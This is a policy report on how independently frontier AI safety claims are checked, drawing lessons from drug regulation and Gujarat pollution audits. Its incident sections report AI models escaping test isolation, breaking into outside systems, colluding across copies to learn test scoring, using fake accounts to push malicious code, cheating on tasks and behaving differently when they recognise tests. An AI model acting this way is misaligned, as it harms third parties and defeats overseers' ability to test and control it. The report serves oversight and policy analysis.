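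Funding for independent reviewers is of little use unless they also get the data. In 2011 the device maker Medtronic faced accusations that researchers it paid had played down the harms of its bone-growth product, Infuse. It gave Yale University the patient data from its trials and $2.5 million for an independent review. Yale chose two teams, which worked separately. Both reported in 2013 that the product had little or no meaningful advantage for patients over a graft of their own bone, and that published articles had underreported its harms. Medtronic paid for the review but could not choose the reviewers or stop them from publishing. Agencies could require the same arrangement before approval, though a firm already under public attack has more reason to volunteer for it.

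### Which features do the work?

No experiment has varied the features of these systems one at a time. But the systems differ enough for a comparison to be useful.

| Reviewer | Access to data | Duty to look for faults | Pay independent of the answer | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA staff | Data on each patient | Yes | Yes | Mostly, for approved drugs |
| NICE's review groups | Company's working model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some figures removed |
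| Nuclear intervenors | Documents exchanged in the case | No, they choose to object | Rarely paid, but often want a refusal | Yes, from the board |
| Boeing's delegated staff | Extensive | Yes, on paper | No, Boeing employed them | No |
| Public commenters | Usually only what is public | No, they choose to comment | Varies | Yes, in the agency's response |

Boeing's delegated staff had more access and expertise than most outsiders will, and some raised the right concerns inside the company, but those concerns did not reach the FAA. Access is therefore not enough when the reviewer's career depends on the applicant. The same problem arises when firms hire their own auditors. Many public commenters, by contrast, are free to object but can't see the evidence they would need.

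Reviewers can be paid independently without taxpayers covering the whole cost. Drug companies pay the FDA more than $4 million for a full review of a new drug, and the fee is the same whether or not the agency approves it. No individual reviewer earns more by approving a drug, though critics worry that an agency funded this way will try to please the industry as a whole.

A duty to criticise industry evidence matters because volunteers don't always do it. NICE's groups examine every company submission, including those for drugs too obscure to attract campaigners, whereas most of the air pollution rules drew no comment from a public interest group. The FDA's committees also show the weakness of optional review, since the agency has consulted them less and less.

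The evidence for publishing reasons is less direct. Publication can't fix a poor review, but it lets outsiders see when an agency has overruled its experts and check whether its explanation is sound. It can also expose problems that the agency wasn't looking for. Turner's team could show how many failed antidepressant trials were missing from the journals because it could read the FDA reviewers' write-ups of them.

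## What safety evidence do frontier AI developers supply, and does outside testing agree?

An agency reviewing a frontier model the way the FDA reviews a drug could start with documents the developer has already written. Large developers publish a *safety framework*, which lists the dangers they watch for, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and sets a threshold for each. The developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026).

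Developers also release a *system card* with each major model, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's own staff usually produce most of the results, but some cards cite outside tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, cites METR's work on whether the model could speed up AI research.

Some developers also write a structured safety argument, which breaks a broad conclusion into claims that each need their own evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about *misalignment*, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, and in each it calls the danger only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

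Four weaker reasons can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each divided the odds of hidden misalignment by three, together they would divide the odds by 81. But if all four relied on tests that the model could recognize as tests, they would all fail for the same reason. A critic can raise this objection without access to the model, which is a good reason for an agency to want the argument set out in steps.

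### Which parts can an outsider check?

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. CB-2 covers a model that could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

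Part of the evidence came from an exercise, whose results are quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in which specialists had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, which is more than seven times as long if a working day is eight hours. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model bad at judging whether an idea was new.

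Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, agrees that the model fell short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have crossed it. The time saved had nearly doubled while feasibility remained low, and the threshold's wording doesn't settle which of these matters more. Similarly, FMCSA accepted the truck beacons without stating how large a difference would count. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for novel weapons by August, so an agency should ask for the old wording and whether Mythos 5.2 would have crossed the old threshold.

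| Part of the evidence | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Definition of the threshold | Only Anthropic's published documents |
| Reasoning from the results to the verdict | The system card, and ideally a cut-off stated in advance |
| The scores | The participants' reports, the grading rules and a second set of graders |
| Whether the model could have done better | Mythos 5.2 itself, with time and specialists |

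Outside testers have trouble getting access to the underlying model. Anthropic offers it to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and gives only approved organisations the less restricted Mythos version (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An outsider who tested Fable's knowledge of biology would mostly be testing the safeguards. Even with access, outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's test exactly. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out that they need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original test, including the prompts and scoring rules, and that models don't give the same answer every time.

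A numerical limit would help, but companies can get around one. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models, as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A later xAI model scored 49%, but this is weak evidence that the model is under the limit, because on a test with 1,000 questions chance can move a score near 50% by about three points in either direction.

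### How this differs from a drug trial

A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out its abilities, a process researchers call *elicitation*. More time, more computing power, better tools or different instructions can all raise the score. A developer that hopes for a low score on a dangerous skill can therefore get one by making less effort, perhaps without anyone intending to cheat. A drug company can't weaken its own drug in a trial this way, though it can choose a weak comparator.

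Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a high score is much more convincing than a low one, because breaking into a network shows that a model can do it, while a model that failed may only have needed another day.

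The developer also decides which version to test. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about these evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations applied, and later added that further tests by Google had confirmed the model was safe. Google may well have run those tests, but outsiders couldn't check the results because Google had only described them.

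Tests also go out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks to measure whether models can hack without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a weakly defended network called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time anyone used it. A cyber test from last spring may therefore no longer distinguish between the models an agency has to decide about, whereas an antidepressant trial from 2000 still describes the same drug.

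### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Outsiders have checked one of OpenAI's most serious judgements and largely agreed with it. OpenAI's framework calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

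In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level for its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (*contamination*). So it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public only between June and August. It also had experts try the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where the model found and exploited unknown flaws.

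AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a network with no deliberately planted weakness. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is above about 78%. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating, especially on the second condition.

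AISI disclosed that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than it had intended. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold than of whether they can get one. Twelve runs on one network also can't establish how the model would do on others. The security firm Irregular used a wider range of targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that success on its "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra. Neither model solved any of its "Elite" challenges. These results support the claim of a large improvement but leave more doubt about how Astra would do against the best-protected targets.

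The agreement over the "Critical" rating is reassuring, but it has little bearing on the decision to release the model. OpenAI had already given the model its highest danger rating, so outside testers could hardly have contradicted it by finding the model dangerous. OpenAI justified the release by arguing that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. AISI ran its tests with those safeguards off, so its results don't show whether they do.

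The published figures on safeguards come from OpenAI's own tests. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that monitors conversations and tighter limits on suspicious accounts. An agency would still learn more from an outside test of the safeguards than from another test of the model without them.

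Outside test results can also come out later than the developer's own. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI published its system card on 17 November, but AISI didn't publish its results until 1 December, so for two weeks the public had only the company's account.

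### Two reports on one incident

Testers can't easily hide from an AI model that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of runs. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 95% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs, and the successor will look four times safer. In its August report, Anthropic listed the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

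An incident in July 2026 showed that the bias can also be in the opposite direction. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the usual safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately allowed. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

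AISI and Anthropic published separate assessments on 23 October. AISI had designed the exercise and let it reach the internet, so it would look better if the model was blamed, while Anthropic would look better if the setup was. Yet each accepted part of the responsibility. AISI had admitted in August that its design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

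AISI counted unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in 9 of 43, or 21%. AISI's total includes other companies' models, while Anthropic counted only its own, so Anthropic published the figure that looks worse for it. If both counted the same runs, the other companies' models took such actions in only one of 79.

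AISI's researchers then replayed the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in its written reasoning, the model often treated its targets as part of the simulation, on grounds that didn't hold up. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

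Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model "knew" it was a test. The July incident supports this advice, since the model described real people as simulated in its reasoning. But the advice does not settle how to interpret good behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and mentioned more often that they were in a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

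The improvement should carry over to real use if training caused it, but may not if the model only recognised that it was being tested. Testers can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but this helps only partly, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Who chooses what the investigator reads?

OpenAI had its own incident that July during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

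METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated copies of the models had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) treated the cooperation as new information. The cooperation matters for safety testing because a developer that tests one copy at a time wouldn't see what hundreds do together.

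METR called its investigation "brief". The models had run on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI controlled access to the most important evidence, the models' logs. However independent METR's judgement was, it could reach conclusions only about the records it saw. An agency that relies on such a report should find out who selected the records, how long the investigators had, and whether the company could ask for changes before publication.

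A company can leave out important records by accident, as Anthropic did. After searching about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests, Anthropic announced in July that Claude models had broken into outside systems in three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

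The second search is much more convincing than the first, but an outsider would struggle to confirm it. With four known incidents in 481 million transcripts, someone who read 10,000 at random would almost certainly find none. A more useful check would be to plant realistic examples among the transcripts and count how many the search catches. That would also test whether Claude reliably reviews other Claude models.

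### One test for every company

System cards are hard to compare because each developer designs its own tests. The security startup Gray Swan partly solves this problem with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which ran AI agents from several companies through the same 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated on their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

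Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and no single company's system card would have shown them. The small gaps at the top deserve less weight, since another 25 scenarios might reverse them. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, because it is a security company and gains customers when people worry about cheating. Developers can train their models on the kinds of scenarios used in a well-known public test, so the tracker may become less informative over time.

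The low figure for GPT-6.2 Astra fits what OpenAI had reported about its predecessor. OpenAI had placed tempting shortcuts in very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests caught GPT-6 Astra going beyond its permitted scope, which OpenAI's test had missed. A model that makes no attempts in one set of tests may still make a fair number in another. Even in the same tests, zero attempts out of 100 would be consistent with a true rate of about 3%.

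### When developers publish bad news

Much of the most damaging evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in. After the summer's incidents, it also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed the break-ins partly on poor security and partly on its models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

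Such disclosures are statements against interest. A company would hardly ever announce that its model had broken into strangers' computers unless it had, so the announcement is strong evidence. An assurance of safety is weaker evidence because the company might give it whether or not the model was safe.

Some statements only appear to go against the company's interest. OpenAI's figure of 56% is embarrassing for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI published it while preparing to release Astra, which scored zero and looked better by comparison. Astra's "Critical" rating did hurt OpenAI, which delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards. But the rating is also evidence to security firms that the product is very good at finding flaws. A poor result in a test of dangerous abilities can also help the developer. Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive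 failures of judgment" supported its case that the model hadn't reached CB-2.

A true admission also doesn't show that the company has admitted everything. A developer that had four incidents and one that had ten could both report four. Outsiders can't assume that a developer's silence means it is hiding incidents, because they don't know how many it has found. Some information would probably have come out anyway, since the owners of the computers might have noticed the intrusion, and California requires developers to report certain serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic's missed transcripts are another reason for caution, because a company can't disclose incidents it hasn't found.

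### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

A dispute in February 2026 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, rather than about test results. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to be rated "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against both misalignment and misuse at this rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without adequate ones.

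Gallagher, who sets out the group's case, points to the system card. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Readers who stopped at the introduction would have missed this, much as readers of the desvenlafaxine abstract missed the failed trials.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. That policy seems sensible, since a model that can't act for long without supervision has less opportunity to do harm by itself, and OpenAI knows best what it meant. But Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both read the text and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous. Even if it was, courts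 often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have written it more clearly, and the same principle would count against OpenAI here.

The weakest part of OpenAI's reply concerns the burden of proof. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If the safeguards apply only once a model is shown to have this ability, and nobody can measure it reliably, they may never apply. An agency that put the burden on the applicant would require the safeguards until OpenAI could show that the ability was absent. OpenAI did something close to this six months later, when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" and strengthened its safeguards and testing without waiting to find out.

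The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so it is also an interested party. But anyone can compare the framework with the system card, and OpenAI's critics have the better case on the wording, though that doesn't establish whether the release was dangerous. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle such a dispute before a model's release, so OpenAI's own interpretation prevailed.

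## Who should check frontier AI developers: auditors they pay, or the state?

An *external auditor* is an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims with access to non-public information. Such an auditor could have examined OpenAI's reading of its framework before the release. But in most industries auditors work for the company they audit, and the best evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from factories in India.

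### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to send the state pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure the plant's air and water pollution. On paper the system has strong safeguards. Audit teams need recertification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false figures can lose its licence.

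Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the figures were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment at 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a different system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random and a central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the remeasurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate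 quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work rather than from hiring more honest firms.

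The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. In pollution audits, two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar figures, but two competent teams testing the same AI model can get different results if they elicit its capabilities differently. A bonus for matching a second team's result could therefore penalize an auditor who found a danger that the second team missed.

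Random rechecks also work best when each auditor does many audits. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each report had a 20% chance of being rechecked, a team that falsified all 15 would have a 96% chance of at least one recheck. An AI auditor that had two clients and falsified both reports would have a 36% chance. With so few frontier developers, somebody should recheck every audit.

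The finding that applies best to AI is that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not produce honest reports while the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plans for auditing AI rely on many of the same safeguards.

### What would an AI auditor see?

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan, *Frontier AI Auditing*, in January 2026. Some of them work for organisations that test AI models or for a company that insures AI risks, and those employers would gain work if audits became common. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

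Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its products. A developer usually has many models, including some that only its staff use, with fewer restrictions than the public version. An auditor could correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and miss a more dangerous model inside the company. The finding could also go out of date within days if the developer relaxed a filter or gave the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each audit depends on, and the audit to lapse when those conditions change.

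Auditors would need versions of the model without safeguards, as well as test logs, incident reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Developers reasonably worry about leaks, so the plan borrows methods from company mergers, where a small team reads secret documents in a controlled room and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have also tried software that lets a tester run tests on a model while keeping both the tests and the model secret, though only on small systems. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, much as buyers do in Milgrom's theory of disclosure when a seller withholds information.

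The plan has four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system. They test several versions of it, switch some filters off and talk to key staff, but they largely accept what the company tells them. They might report finding no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first audits at this level.

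At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its decision records with its policies, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Auditors with this access could have looked for the further tests that Google said it had run on its Deep Think mode.

AAL-3 auditors stay for years and can examine any model, record or decision. They also track the company's use of computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as a gap in the accounts. AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume the company is trying to deceive them. Several independent teams would inspect its buildings at short notice and test samples of its hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this with checking compliance with an arms control treaty, and think a safety agreement between the United States and China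 might require it.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss | When feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, and problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 |
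| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An agency that receives an audit should check the audit's level first. A clean AAL-1 report is decent evidence that a model has no obvious dangerous abilities, but almost no evidence that the company has told the auditors everything.

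### Would the auditors be independent?

Under the plan, lead auditors could hold no shares in the developer, and nobody's pay could depend on the findings. Audit firms would have to keep consulting separate from auditing, and staff would normally wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. A national body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Congress created a similar body for financial auditors after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had missed or tolerated fraud.

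Some of these rules may be hard to apply in such a small industry. Financial regulators often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An audit firm that earned all its fees equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that an auditor with a fixed fee may still soften its findings in order to be hired again. They want research on other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, but they require someone other than the developer to pay only at AAL-3 and above. The options include a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat experiment is a strong reason to choose soon,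 since it found widespread false reporting under roughly the arrangement their plan would allow at AAL-1 and AAL-2.

The plan leaves most auditing to private organisations. Its reasons are that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as models change, and that a government that both regulates AI and conducts all the audits would hold too much power. Governments would still set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones.

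The argument about specialists is weaker than it sounds, because one of the largest teams that test frontier models already belongs to a government. By the paper's own count, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research, another private tester, has 15 to 20. The argument about power is better, because a government could use sole control of the tests to obtain a model for its own use or to punish a company that has annoyed it.

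### What has the US government arranged?

Federal testing rests mainly on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't provide for tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons or might pursue aims of its own.

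On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal safety controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It allows for these steps to become law later.

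The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies have now accepted.

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an external auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
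| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary. They set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. An auditor hired on 31 December may then have no minimum standards to audit against for another month. The published deadlines also don't specify how much the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the report, so the result could be anything from a light AAL-1 review to a serious AAL-2 audit.

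Each company hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Gujarat's regulator could at least close a plant. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Clayton may also let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

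The accord still has some value. A company that promised the president an audit and then skipped it would suffer some embarrassment, and an auditor with modest access may still find things that the company's staff have overlooked. A shortage of auditors may be a bigger problem. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that specialist safety-testing organizations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, and six companies now have to hire from among them by the same day.

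### Does a release already need the government's consent?

The June order expressly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models, and the task force can't impose one without authority from Congress.

In practice, however, developers may already wait for the government's approval before each release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an AI policy newsletter, describes a bill that would require this approval as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". That would be unsurprising, because the government also buys AI services and controls technology exports, so developers have good reasons not to defy it over a "voluntary" test.

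But a remark in a newsletter is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that officials have ever refused a release. It's more likely that some developers treat officials' consent as necessary than that every release depends on it.

If consent is now necessary, its informality is a problem for both developers and the public. A licensing law would have to state what an applicant must prove, and a developer that was refused a licence could appeal. With informal approval, the developer doesn't know the standard of proof, and the public can't tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe, because they favoured the company, or because they had no time to examine it.

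### California, New York and the European Union

Binding rules elsewhere mostly require developers to disclose what they do. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

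The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to independent external evaluations of their riskiest models if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that many developers had signed by the end of 2025, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later.

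The exception for a shortage of evaluators is reasonable while there are so few, but it gives a developer little reason to help increase their number. A regulator could require any developer that uses the exception to name the evaluators it approached and explain why each was unsuitable.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

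| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What the developer must show | Evaluation results, with no binding federal safety standard to meet | Enough to win approval before release | That the model meets safety standards set by the government |
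| Who can block a release | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary |

The bills seem to place the burden of proof differently. Under MONITOR, a developer needs approval, so weak evidence should mean no release. FRONTIER gives officials the power to block dangerous models, which could require them to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it. Without a binding standard, they might also have to argue each time about what counts as dangerous. The burden of proof matters a lot for frontier models, because a hurried test will most likely leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous.

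Of the three, only SAFE would make developers submit models for testing before using them internally. Approval only at release would miss a model that a company uses for months on its own research. SAFE would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models harmed others through actions nobody intended.

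Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, which is a serious weakness. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, but without the evaluators and standards that the rest of the bill provides.

The word "independent" needs the most scrutiny in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, because the auditors in Gujarat were also separate firms with official certificates. An organisation that developers select and pay could reproduce Gujarat's old system, while one that the regulator assigns and pays from a levy would resemble the new one. If the final text of either bill leaves this choice to the developer, requiring random assignment and rechecks would probably improve it more than lengthening the list of tests.

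### Can government testers stay independent?

SAFE uses government staff so that developers don't pay their own testers, but government testers have employers too. The US testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two anonymous former officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

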